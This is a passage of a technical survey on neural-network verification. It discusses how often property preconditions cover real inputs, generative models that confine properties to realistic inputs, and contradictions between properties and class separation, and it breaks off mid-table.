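Their argument starts with a test image of the digit 1 and the training image closest to it. The network classifies an altered version of the training image as an 8, and this version is at a distance of 0.2 from the original, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. A verifier can therefore prove robustness around the training image only within a ball whose radius ε is below 0.2. The test image is much further away, so it lies outside every such ball. A better verifier would not help, because the network does misclassify the altered image.

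Geng and colleagues then measured the distances between all pairs of images of the same digit. For every digit, even the closest pair was clearly more than 0.05 apart. The largest ε for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, so a ball of that size around one image contains no other image of the same digit. One very different pixel is enough to make the distance between two images large. If two people write a 1 with slightly different slants, some pixel is nearly black in one image and nearly white in the other, which puts the images almost 1 apart.

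Robustness proofs can still be used to estimate how often a verifier would succeed on new inputs. If it proves robustness around 720 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images, it should also do so for about 72% of new images from the same source. Proving robustness around a particular new image requires running the verifier on that image.

Support also depends on the purpose of the property. If the worry is that an attacker will slightly alter known images, support should be measured on a sample of slightly altered known images, where small balls have high support. The 0% figure applies to the more common goal of proving something about images the network has not yet seen. For that goal, Geng and colleagues propose preconditions that specify which neurons are on or off, and one of these covered 84% of the test images of the digit 1.

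### Why volume is a poor substitute

The share of the input space that a verified region fills is not a substitute for measuring coverage on a sample. The braking property's precondition fills 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, of the input space but covers only 1.2% of the recorded steps, because driving is not spread evenly over distances and speeds.

With more inputs, a region's volume is almost unrelated to how much of the data it contains. A ball with ε = 0.05 in 30 dimensions is a box with sides of 0.1, so its volume is 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Casadio and colleagues give a total volume of 2.89 × 10⁻²⁷ for all such balls around robot questions, and 6.14 × 10⁻⁵ for the box that encloses the training data. The balls' total volume is about 5 × 10⁻²³ of the box's, yet they contain 38.47% of the altered sentences. The large trimmed box has about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the total volume of the rephrasing boxes, but its support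 is only three percentage points higher.

This is because a box's volume is the product of its widths in all dimensions. In 30 dimensions, trimming every side by 2.3% halves the volume, although few sampled inputs are likely to fall outside the trimmed box. For colour images with 3,072 values, trimming each side by about 0.02% is enough to halve it. Geng and colleagues point out that a tenfold increase in ε makes the region for such an image 10³⁰⁷² times as large. We can't tell from that ratio whether the larger region contains a second photograph.

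Volume is easier to interpret when there are only a few inputs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on ACAS Xu, draws the area in which a network advises a weak left turn during a head-on encounter. Verified boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of that area. An engineer can see the gaps in such a drawing, but 4.23% would be the support only if aircraft were equally likely to be anywhere in the area.

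### Competition properties that no logged input met

*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether low support is a problem beyond ε-balls, for properties over physical quantities, even though the people who write those properties presumably have real situations in mind. It looked at two kinds of network that run parts of the internet. A video-streaming network chooses the quality of the next few seconds of video, and a congestion-control network decides how fast a computer should send data.

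Video streaming and congestion control both have older, hand-written algorithms that engineers trust. For video streaming, Chaudhary and colleagues ran two such algorithms on recorded network conditions and logged the inputs at each step. This gave 77,981 observations from 128 recordings, and 27,837 from 143 separate test recordings. For congestion control, they took existing logs of two widely used algorithms and discarded observations outside the range on which the neural networks are normally trained, which left about 130,000 for training and 40,000 for testing. They then checked the logged inputs against the properties used for these tasks in the 2023 verification competition. No logged input met any of the preconditions, so the support was zero for both tasks.

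These properties came from the NN4Sys benchmark. In *NN4SysBench*, Lin, He and colleagues say they designed templates for the properties from their own understanding of each system and borrowed some ideas from earlier verification work. One template requires a video player not to choose the worst quality when download conditions are good. Another requires a sender not to slow down when network conditions are good. A script then uses a random seed to generate as many properties from the templates as the user requests.

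The requirements sound reasonable, so the problem probably lies in the ranges used to represent "good conditions". One plausible cause is the number of inputs, which is 30 for the congestion-control network and 48 for the video network. If each of 30 ranges independently included 80% of the logged values, only 0.12% of the logged inputs would fall within all of them. Real inputs are correlated, so the loss would usually be smaller, but ranges that each include most logged values can still exclude nearly all inputs when combined.

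Lin and colleagues built the benchmark to show verifier developers what kinds of problem computer systems pose, and they state that its properties are subjective and often "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey". Three of the four researchers who reported the zero support also worked on the benchmark. The four were presenting their own tool, which mines properties from logs, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in hand-written properties, but the measurement is simple enough for others to repeat.

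The competition kept using NN4Sys. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) labels its results "Nn4sys 2023", which suggests that the organisers reused the 2023 problems. It describes the benchmark as including video streaming and two database tasks. NN4Sys also appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and in the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues. It is unclear whether anyone revised the properties between editions. Support does not affect the competition's scoring, and nobody seems to have published a support figure for the later sets.

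### What a count of zero shows

The true share of inputs that meet the precondition may be above zero even if none of the sampled inputs does. If the true share is p, the chance that none of n independent samples meets the precondition is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound. If the true share were any larger, a count of zero would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

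With n = 77,981, the bound is about 0.004%, or one step in 26,000. A service that delivers a billion pieces of video a day could still enter the region 38,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent, but successive steps of one recording are not. If a connection is fast now, it will probably be fast four seconds from now, so hundreds of steps from one recording may contain little more information than a few. The cautious approach is to treat each recording as one sample. If none of the 128 recordings enters the region, the upper bound on the share of recordings that ever do is 3/128, or about 2.3%. This is around 600 times weaker than the bound from counting steps. The true strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, depending on how quickly conditions change.

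The same caution applies to counts above zero. The 120 steps that met the braking precondition could come from 40 separate emergencies or from two long ones. Counting the drives that contain these steps distinguishes the two cases.

Both bounds apply only to the conditions that the sample represents. If all 128 recordings come from one kind of connection, they provide little evidence about other kinds, such as satellite links.

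### How the sample changes the answer

A controller influences its own future inputs. For example, a video player that chooses low quality fills its buffer (the video it has downloaded but not yet played), so its later inputs will show a full buffer. A log therefore records the situations that one particular controller gets into.

Chaudhary and colleagues mined a set of video properties from the logs of the trusted algorithms. On the training recordings, these properties had 95% support in the log of one trusted algorithm, but only 17% in the log of the smallest neural network they tested. An older set of hand-written properties, which describe extreme conditions, had between 1% and 9% support in the logs of the trusted algorithms and about 25% in the logs of the same small network. So the network often entered extreme states that the trusted algorithms mostly avoided.

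Chaudhary and colleagues got the zero result for the competition properties from logs of the trusted algorithms. A neural network might reach regions that those algorithms never enter, which weakens the result. For a network about to be deployed, a log of that network in operation or in a realistic simulation is a better sample, with the trusted algorithms' logs as a comparison.

Artificial samples can be unrepresentative. The altered sentences in the chatbot study were all variants of training sentences, so they probably lie closer to the verified balls than a new user's question would. If so, the 1.95% and 0.09% overstate how often the verified regions would contain real questions. The boxes built from word changes also had an advantage, because the sample contained the same kinds of word change.

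In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the boxes that Marabou had proved. On medical queries, Marabou proved 70.61% of the boxes for one classifier, and those boxes held 70.05% of the sample. As the paper defines them, the boxes and the sample come from the same set of rephrasings, so every sampled sentence starts out inside the box built from it, and the second percentage mostly repeats the first. New questions from real users would be a much harder test.

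Some generated inputs are also unlikely to occur. When the researchers asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase the query "Hair loss!", one of its answers was "Baldness is upon thee!" Including this sentence counts in a region's favor, but few patients will type it. Other rephrasings change the meaning, so a region can include sentences of the wrong class.

### Rare states and impossible states

The main objection to judging properties by support is that the rarest states may be the ones most worth verifying. ACAS Xu is designed for moments when two aircraft are about to collide, which almost never occur in normal flight. Similarly, a careful driver's log may contain no step that meets the braking precondition. Testing is weakest in these states because data is scarce, so a proof adds the most there, and deleting every property with low support would remove some of the best ones.

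The objection holds for ordinary logs, but records of near-collisions partly answer it. Suppose investigators have 200 such records, and 90 of them meet the braking precondition. The property then has 45% support among the cases it was written for, even if its support in everyday driving is close to zero. If many of the other 110 records begin beyond 20 m, they confirm that the set needs a property for longer distances.

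But the objection does not apply to properties about states that cannot occur. A region can have a low count because its states are rare or because they are impossible, so someone has to find out which.

One trustworthy log entry or one realistic simulated run is enough to show that a state is possible. Showing that a state is impossible takes an argument from physics or from the design of the system, because a state could still occur even if it never appears in the logs or simulations.

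In the video example, each piece of video lasts 4 seconds and the buffer holds at most 60 seconds. While the player downloads a piece for T seconds, it plays up to T seconds from the buffer, and then it adds the new 4 seconds. If the last download took 20 seconds, the buffer now holds at most 60 − 20 + 4 = 44 seconds. A precondition that requires a buffer of at least 50 seconds and a last download of 20 to 30 seconds therefore describes only impossible states. A linear program with just these bounds still has solutions, but it has none once one adds the inequality "buffer plus last download time is at most 64", which holds for downloads of up to a minute. The emptiness test for preconditions can thus also detect impossible states if someone supplies the laws that connect the inputs.

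Such laws rest on assumptions that need checking. Suppose a braking network receives the current distance to the vehicle ahead and the distance a tenth of a second earlier. At a closing speed of at most 30 m/s, the distance to the same vehicle can shrink by only 3 m in that time. But the distance can drop from 80 m to 10 m when another car cuts in, because the vehicle ahead is then a different one. A faulty sensor can also report a distance that no real vehicle has. An input should therefore count as possible if the network can receive it, even if the reading is false.

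If the state is impossible, the proof is harmless but is not evidence of safety. If the state is rare but possible, the property should stay, with a note on how the state could arise and how bad a wrong output would be. If nobody can tell whether the state is possible, the property's low support remains unresolved.

There are usually no such laws to add for sentences and images. Sentences are discrete, so most points in an embedding box don't correspond to any sentence, and Casadio and colleagues warn that the smallest balls may contain no sentence other than the one at the centre. Every point in an image box is a picture, but most are photographs with faint noise added.

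## Confining a property to realistic inputs with a generative model

No simple rule distinguishes photographs from noise, but a neural network can learn much of the difference from examples. A generative network turns a short list of numbers into something that resembles its training data, such as a picture of a shoe. When a property includes this network as an input distribution model, the verifier considers only inputs that the network can produce.

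### Putting a generator in front of the network

The numbers that go into a generator M are its latent variables, written z, and they range over the latent space. With a generator, the property "for all x, P(x) implies Q(N(x))" becomes

for all z in Z, P(M(z)) implies Q(N(M(z))),

where Z is a bounded region of the latent space. The outputs of M are the inputs of N, so the two join into one larger network that an existing verifier can search. If the verifier finds a bad z, running M on it produces the input that N gets wrong. If no bad z exists, N has the property on everything that M produces from Z.

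Suppose a generator for the braking network has learned only that shorter distances go with higher closing speeds. It has one latent variable, which follows a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and it produces

d = 50 + 10z and v = 15 − 3z.

The braking property applies when d ≤ 20 and v ≥ 15, which now means z ≤ −3. If Z runs from −5 to 5, the verifier checks distances from 0 to 20 m at closing speeds from 24 to 30 m/s. In that range, the brake score is at least 0.6 and the coast score is 0.2, so the property holds. If Z runs only from −2 to 2, no z meets the precondition, so the proof is vacuous.

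The same generator can hide a fault. With a coast score of 0.35, the original property fails at d = 20 m and v = 15 m/s. But this generator always pairs 20 m with 24 m/s, so it never produces that input, and the verifier reports a proof.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the construction to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. (Sydney Katz is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) Their generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two latent variables for details like which runway markings are in view, and produces an image of 8 × 16 pixels. Because position is an input, a property can require that the aircraft stay on the runway, which nobody could write in terms of pixels. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded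 the steering command in each, and traced where the aircraft could go next. For starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, they proved that the controller brings the aircraft close to the centre within 16 seconds, provided that the camera produces only images the generator can produce. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes this approach as the state of the art for controllers that work from images.

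### DFV and the realism of counterexamples

Later in 2021, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues presented a general version called DFV in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*. DFV combines any suitable generator, property and tool, where the tool is either a verifier or a falsifier. A falsifier looks for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

Most of DFV's generators came from variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a few latent variables, and a decoder, which approximately rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes the latent variables towards a standard Gaussian. DFV keeps only the decoder, which turns Gaussian random numbers into new images. Verifiers need bounded inputs, so DFV limits each latent variable to the range from −c to c.

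The study covered seven tools, two networks and 93 generators, but it compared all seven tools on only one generator and one network. That network classifies pictures of clothing, and the 20 properties include "if the network classifies an image as a sneaker, it ranks sandal above shirt". The decoder had to be tiny for the verifiers to handle it, so it had two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 neurons. Toledo and colleagues set c to 3 and ran each tool five times on each property.

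Each counterexample's realism score was its average similarity to 100 reconstructions of it by a larger VAE. This VAE had learned only clothing, so it reconstructed noise badly. The median score rose from below 0.1 without the generator to above 0.6 with it, and the counterexamples changed from something close to random noise to recognisable boots, trousers and sandals.

The counterexamples tended to score higher than real test images. Toledo and colleagues take this as a sign that the counterexamples belong to the distribution. But small VAEs generate smooth, simple images, which another VAE trained on the same data can probably reconstruct easily. So although the score detects noise well, it may be a poor guide to which of two plausible images is more realistic.

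Proofs were much rarer than counterexamples. No verifier proved a property on the original network. With the generator, one of the three verifiers, nnenum, produced 25 proofs. There are only 20 properties, so these must include repeated runs, and they could cover as few as five distinct properties. The comparison is also imperfect because nnenum had stopped with a floating-point error on many of the original problems.

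Toledo and colleagues then varied the decoder's design across 90 VAEs. They used only PGD, a falsifier, because the verifiers could not handle the larger models. Among decoders with eight latent variables, the median realism score rose from 0.58 with one hidden layer to 0.79 with four, while PGD found fewer counterexamples. On one decoder, increasing c from 0.25 to 1.25 raised the number of counterexamples from 25 to 95.

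The choice of generator mattered even more for the second network, which steers a drone and has over 475,000 neurons. Without a generator, PGD found violations of all ten properties in all five runs. With a VAE, it found 28 violations of six properties. With a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, misclassifies as real, it found nine violations of two properties. At least four properties had violations under one generator and none under the other. Failing to find a violation doesn't prove that a property holds, but someone who had used only the GAN would have judged the drone's network much more favorably.

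### How much of the distribution the bounds cover

Toledo and colleagues state that c = 5 means verifying 99.99994% of the distribution, which is correct for a single latent variable. With several variables, the percentage depends on whether the region is a ball, which limits the distance from the centre, or a cube, which limits each variable separately. The table gives the share of a standard Gaussian that lies in each region.

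| Latent variables | Ball of radius 5 | Cube with c = 5 | Cube with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99994% | 99.99994% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 99.9996% | 99.9999% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 80% | 99.999% | 94.7% |
| 512 | practically 0% | 99.97% | 25% |

The paper explains c using the ball, but DFV verifies the cube, because verifiers cannot handle the ball's curved boundary. The cube's coverage at c = 5 is therefore close to the stated figure. The seven-tool comparison, with two latent variables and c = 3, covered 99.5% of the distribution. The drone generators had 512 latent variables, so c = 3 would leave out three quarters of the distribution. It is safer to first choose the share of the distribution to cover and then derive c from it. To cover 99% with 20 latent variables, for example, the cube needs c = 3.48.

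The cube covers more of the distribution because it is much larger, but most of the extra space is nearly empty. In 20 dimensions, a typical sample lies about 4.5 from the centre, while the corners of the cube with c = 5 are 22.4 away. The ball of radius 5 fills only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the cube's volume. The decoder has had almost no training on points outside the ball, and a single strange image from there is enough to make a proof fail.

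Katz, Corso and colleagues had a similar problem. Their generator often produced images with artefacts near the edge of its latent space, so they cut the range of both latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8. Those variables were uniformly distributed, so the cut removed 36% of the latent distribution. They report that the cut had little effect on how closely the generator could match the training images.

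All these percentages describe the random numbers fed to the decoder, and would describe real images only if the decoder had learned the distribution correctly. A VAE also does not guarantee that ordinary images come from the centre of the latent space and unusual ones from its edge, so shrinking c does not reliably restrict the property to more typical inputs.

### VeriFlow and the likeliest inputs

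Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *VeriFlow*, designed a generator that does keep this order. It is a flow, an invertible network F with as many latent variables as the input has values, so every image corresponds to exactly one z. The probability density that the flow assigns to an image x is

p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|.

Here p_B is the density of the base distribution, from which z is drawn, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F⁻¹. The determinant of J measures how much F⁻¹ expands or shrinks volume around x.

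VeriFlow keeps this determinant constant because uneven stretching can change which inputs are more likely. Suppose a single latent variable has density ½e^(−|z|), and F leaves negative values alone but multiplies positive ones by 10. In the latent space, z = 0.5 has a density of 0.30 and z = −1.5 has a density of 0.11. After F is applied, the first density falls to 0.03 and the second stays at 0.11, so their order is reversed. If F changes volume by the same factor everywhere, the order stays the same.

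The main building block is the additive coupling layer, which copies some variables and uses them to shift the others:

y₁ = z₁ and y₂ = z₂ + m(z₁).

If m(z₁) is ReLU(2z₁), the layer sends (1, 0.5) to (1, 2.5), and subtracting 2 from the second coordinate recovers the original point. The layer only shifts points by m(z₁) along one direction, so it preserves volume however complicated m is. VeriFlow surrounds these layers with invertible linear maps that mix the variables. When m is a ReLU network, F is piecewise affine, meaning it is a linear function plus a constant on each of finitely many pieces. Verifiers built for ReLU networks can handle F directly.

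The upper density level set for a probability q contains all inputs whose density exceeds a threshold, with the threshold chosen so that the set has probability q. It is the likeliest q of the distribution. Suppose the base density depends only on the norm of z, its distance from the centre, and falls as the norm grows. Abu Zaid and colleagues prove that the level set is then exactly what F produces from

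‖z‖ < r(q),

where r(q) is the radius within which z falls with probability q. A Gaussian would give a round ball. VeriFlow instead measures the norm as the sum of the absolute values, so the ball has flat sides and linear constraints can describe it. With two latent variables that each have density ½e^(−|z|), the likeliest 90% of inputs come from |z₁| + |z₂| < 3.89.

A proof for q = 0.9 means that the property holds everywhere in the region that contains 90% of the flow's own samples. The other 10% remain unverified, so even with a perfect flow, a network that receives a million inputs a day would get 100,000 unverified ones. Rare emergencies are likely to be among them, so a property about emergencies needs a flow trained on emergency records or a search of the low-density tail. The 2024 version of *VeriFlow* includes such a search for unusual handwritten digits that a classifier labels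 with too much confidence.

High density also does not guarantee a typical input. With 100 latent variables of the kind above, the sum of absolute values averages 100, and the most likely 1% of points are those with a sum below about 78. This 1% includes a point with one variable at 78 and the other 99 at zero, although a variable's absolute value averages 1. Random sampling would practically never produce this point, but solvers tend to return extreme points. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that such points often turn into unrealistic images, even within the most likely 1%. They got better results from a base distribution with a log-normal norm. By the same calculation, that distribution reduces the extreme variable from 78 times the average size to about 28 times, which is still far from typical.

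### Testing whether the flow is calibrated

An invertible flow can be run backwards to map real images to latent points. If the flow has learned the distribution of images correctly, these points should look like samples from the base distribution. Abu Zaid and colleagues test the points' distances from the centre and their directions separately.

The distances are tested with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, over all radii, between the share of images within a radius and the share that the base distribution predicts. A probability plot shows the gap at every radius. For a flow trained on handwritten zeros, the statistic was 0.0375, with a p-value of 0.152, so a correct flow would show a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The other digits gave similar results, though some missed the acceptance threshold.

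This test gives less reassurance as q gets closer to 1. A gap of 3.75 percentage points matters little at q = 0.9, where the region would hold between 86% and 94% of the images. At q = 0.99, the same gap could mean that 4.75% of images lie outside the region instead of 1%, nearly five times as many.

The latent points' directions were not distributed as they should be. Each latent variable should be positive half the time, but only about half of the 784 variables passed the test for this. A second test, of whether the points were spread evenly over all directions, gave a p-value of practically zero.

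With two latent variables, a flow can already pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose all real images lie along the positive z₁ axis, at exactly the predicted distances. The region for q = 0.9 then holds 90% of the images, but most of it contains no data and may decode into images unlike any real one. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that their regions contain the true level sets along with some unrealistic inputs. There is good evidence for the unrealistic inputs, but the tests do not establish that the regions contain the true level sets. The distance test shows only that a region holds about the right share of images, which need not be the likeliest ones. If images are concentrated in certain directions, the true level set extends further in those directions, and the flow's region cuts off some likely images while keeping less likely ones.

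Taking the radius from the data corrects a moderate mismatch in distances. If 1,000 held-out images are sorted by distance from the centre, using the 900th distance as the radius gives a region that contains 90% of them. A new image from the same source then has about a 90% chance of falling inside. After this recalibration, q is the region's support on the held-out sample.

VAEs and GANs don't allow such a direct count. A decoder with two latent variables can produce only a two-dimensional surface of images in a 784-dimensional space, and a real image almost never lies exactly on it.

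### What verifiers have proved with these generators

Abu Zaid and colleagues used their flow to state robustness for a whole region. For every z in the region and every x′ within ε of F(z), the classifier must give x′ and F(z) the same class. A single proof could then replace separate proofs for hundreds of images. On handwritten zeros, with a small, 91% accurate classifier, Marabou proved the property for ε = 0.001 in 3.7 seconds. Proving robustness one image at a time took more than 3.7 seconds in total after about 170 images with Marabou, or 160 with α,β-CROWN.

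However, the proof covered only a small box that contained less than 1% of the intended level set, because Marabou behaved erratically when the property combined several networks. Abu Zaid and colleagues acknowledge that the running times may be optimistic. ε is also tiny, about a quarter of one brightness step. In the 2024 version, the proofs covered only part of the most likely 1%, for images of 10 × 10 pixels. When the researchers enlarged that part, Marabou reached its 200-second time limit on a region that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds. Neither version reports a proof for a complete level set, so nobody can yet state a value of q for the regions these experiments verified.

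The flow's quality is probably not the main obstacle. VeriFlow assigned higher likelihoods than MACow, an earlier flow with a constant determinant, on all 13 image collections tested.

Verifiers have had more success with generators that only alter a known image. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained VAEs that take an image and return a rotated, blurred or foggier version, depending on z. They also developed a way to verify the S-shaped functions that image generators usually have in their last layer. DFV had replaced these functions with ReLUs. For each of 100 correctly classified images, they tried to prove that the class stays the same for every z of size up to δ.

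| Change to the image | Proved at δ = 0.1 | Proved at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, handwritten digits | 99 | 89 |
| Rotation, handwritten digits | 51 | 1 |
| Brightness, colour photographs | 97 | 86 |
| Fog, colour photographs | 84 | 11 |

These proofs are numerous enough to be useful, but they cover modest changes. The range from −0.5 to 0.5 contains only 38% of the probability in a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, and that share shrinks with each additional latent variable.

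### Specification networks

A second network can also define a condition that the input must meet, instead of generating the input. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call this a specification network. To check that a car brakes at stop signs, one can train a network g to recognise the signs and verify that "if g detects a stop sign, the controller brakes". To restrict a property to realistic inputs, g can be an autoencoder, with the precondition that it reconstructs the input to within a distance ε. This admits images close to ones the autoencoder can produce, whereas DFV admits only images that its generative model can produce.

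Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on small networks. For handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every task except one, which timed out. With the autoencoder, the counterexamples resembled digits instead of noise. For traffic signs, the verifier proved that, on every possible image, if g detected a given sign, the other network recognised it too. This agreement between two separately trained networks is surprising, and Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains it. It would also occur if g reported no detection on any image, so the emptiness test is needed here.

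### Inputs that the generator cannot produce

The main objection to all these methods is that the generator's errors become errors in the property. Katz, Corso and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, as do Wu and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues reply that a counterexample is a picture, so people can look at it and decide whether the generator or the network being verified failed. If the picture is unrealistic, the generator needs more training data for that region. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same argument. This argument works when the generator produces unrealistic inputs, because people can investigate the false alarms they cause. But when the generator omits real inputs, there is no picture to inspect, and the verifier reports a proof. A bad generator can even make proofs easier. If it always returns the same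 image, proving any property takes at most one run of the network.

Something similar happened in the taxiing study, where one of the generators that Katz, Corso and colleagues trained seemed to draw only stretches of runway between the dashes of the centreline. A proof with that generator would not have covered any image in which a dash was visible. They caught the problem by finding the closest image the generator could draw to each training image at the same position and heading, and they chose a generator with smaller distances. This tests directly for omissions, though held-out images would make the test stricter. All the images also came from one 200-metre stretch of a single runway in a flight simulator, so even distances of zero would not show that the generator covers other runways or bad weather.

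There is some theoretical support for VAEs here. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) proves that a sufficiently well-trained VAE of the image-altering kind can produce something close to each real altered image. Close is not identical, and a network may treat the two differently. One could allow for this by verifying every input within a margin β of each generated one:

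for all z in Z and all x′, ‖x′ − M(z)‖ ≤ β implies Q(N(x′)).

VeriFlow proves a robustness property of a similar form, but only up to a margin of 0.001. Images of the same handwritten digit lie more than 0.05 apart, so a useful margin may have to be many times larger.

Verifiers can also check some aspects of the generator. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator draws the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The task is to prove that the estimate matches the request. This check could expose a generator that draws vehicles in the wrong place. But the second network also learned from data and can be wrong, and the check cannot reveal scenes that the generator never draws.

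Calibration on held-out images addresses only omissions that the sample can reveal. If the logs contain no snow, a flow can pass every test without learning anything about snow. The overall share of images inside the region can also hide a missing group. If 5% of the images show night driving, a region that contains 95% of all images might contain no night images. Computing the share separately for night, rain and each camera would reveal the gap.

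A classifier is most likely to fail on inputs missing from its training data, and a generator trained on the same data is unlikely to produce them, so verification can miss these failures. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specification network on different data and preferably giving it a different design. Even then, the guarantee does not cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose an input that the generator is very unlikely to produce.

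## Properties that demand the wrong output

Even when a property's precondition covers exactly the inputs that occur in practice, its postcondition can require the wrong output for some of them. A correct network then fails the property, and any network that passes gives a wrong answer somewhere. A solver can find the error if it makes two properties conflict, but if the error is within a single property, only someone who knows the right output can find it.

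### Contradictions between properties

Two properties, "P₁ implies Q₁" and "P₂ implies Q₂", contradict each other if

some input x meets both P₁ and P₂, but no output y meets both Q₁ and Q₂.

No network N can satisfy two properties if some input x meets both input conditions but no output meets both output conditions, because N(x) would have to meet both. Two satisfiability queries can detect this. The properties clash if the query about inputs returns "sat" and the query about outputs returns "unsat". Neither query involves the network, so linear programs are enough when the conditions are linear. Ordinary properties have to be negated by hand for the standard file format, but these queries do not.

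Suppose a colleague who dislikes needless braking adds the property "d ≥ 15 implies that coast scores above brake". The input query combines this with the precondition of the braking property:

0.15 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.2 and 0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.

The input query returns "sat", for instance with x₁ = 0.175 and x₂ = 0.75, which represent 17.5 m and 22.5 m/s. The output query requires both brake above coast and coast above brake, so it returns "unsat". The two properties therefore conflict at every distance from 15 to 20 m when the speed is 15 m/s or more.

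Without this test, the verifier would prove the braking property for the example network and refute the new one. An engineer might then retrain the network until it satisfies the new property, which would make the braking property fail. With the test, people can instead decide what the car should do at 17.5 m and 22.5 m/s, when contact is 0.8 seconds away. If it should brake, adding v ≤ 5 to the new property removes the overlap.

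The test finds no contradiction if both postconditions say "at least as high as" instead of "higher than", because a network can satisfy both by giving the two actions equal scores throughout the overlap. Checking properties in pairs can also miss a conflict among three. If the network had a third action, "hold speed", properties covering the same input could require brake to score above coast, coast above hold, and hold above brake. A network can satisfy any two of these properties but not all three.

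Properties that narrowly avoid a contradiction can still be unreasonable. If the new property started at 20.1 m, the properties would not overlap. But if each also required its output to lead by 0.1, the difference between the two outputs would have to change by 0.2 over 10 cm, and a small sensor error could change the decision.

### Class separation

When local robustness properties use the dataset's labels as the required answers, two properties contradict each other if their examples have different labels and their ε-balls overlap. The balls overlap exactly when their centres are at most 2ε apart, because the midpoint is then within ε of both.

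Suppose two examples have different correct labels and the balls around them overlap. If robustness only requires the network to give every input in a ball the same class as the example at its center, the network can satisfy both properties by giving both examples the same class, but it then misclassifies at least one of them. A chain of overlapping balls from a handwritten 3 to a handwritten 8 would force the network to give every image in the chain the same class.

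Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). The last column of the table is half the measured separation.

| Collection | Typical ε in robustness research | Closest training images of different classes | ε at which balls first touch |
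|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

At the typical values of ε, balls around differently labelled training images do not overlap. However, some MNIST research uses ε = 0.4. The closest differently labelled MNIST training images are 0.737 apart, which is less than 2 × 0.4, so their balls overlap and no network can satisfy the properties for all training images.

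Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a suitable classifier exists, namely the one that assigns each input to the nearest class. An example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If it moves by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the classifier still labels it correctly. This classifier therefore satisfies any set of ball properties that passes the overlap test.

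Before computing the minimum, Yang and colleagues removed a few very noisy images and the identical pictures with different labels that the overlap test is meant to find. One SVHN picture appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5. Three Restricted ImageNet pictures are each labelled both as a cat and as a dog. The distance within each pair is zero, so the properties conflict for every ε.

Separation is also less common outside image collections. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) applied the measure to 13 other datasets and found eight fully separated. The other five contained examples with very similar features but different labels, mostly where the features had been reduced to yes-or-no values. In the worst dataset, separating the classes would have required discarding 32% of the examples.

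Half the separation is an upper limit on ε, not a recommended value. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 the ε that gave the best overall accuracy in training was less than a fifth of the limit.

### Regions in which the right answer changes

A ball can be wrong without touching any other ball. Suppose experts decide that the car should brake when contact is less than 1.5 seconds away and coast otherwise. At d = 20 and v = 15, contact is 1.33 seconds away, so braking is right. But the ball with ε = 0.05 around that point reaches d = 25 and v = 13.5, where contact is 1.85 seconds away and the car should coast. A network that follows the experts' rule fails this robustness property. The largest acceptable ε comes from solving

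(20 + 100ε) / (15 − 30ε) = 1.5,

which gives about 0.017.

For images there is no such equation, so people have to judge. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, which are altered inputs within ε of the original for which the right answer has changed but the network's answer has not. In ordinary adversarial examples, the network's answer changes while the right answer is supposed to stay the same.

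The researchers made these images from MNIST digits in two ways. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to change each pixel of the test image by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then each classified 100 images, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

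| ε | Altered by the algorithm | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
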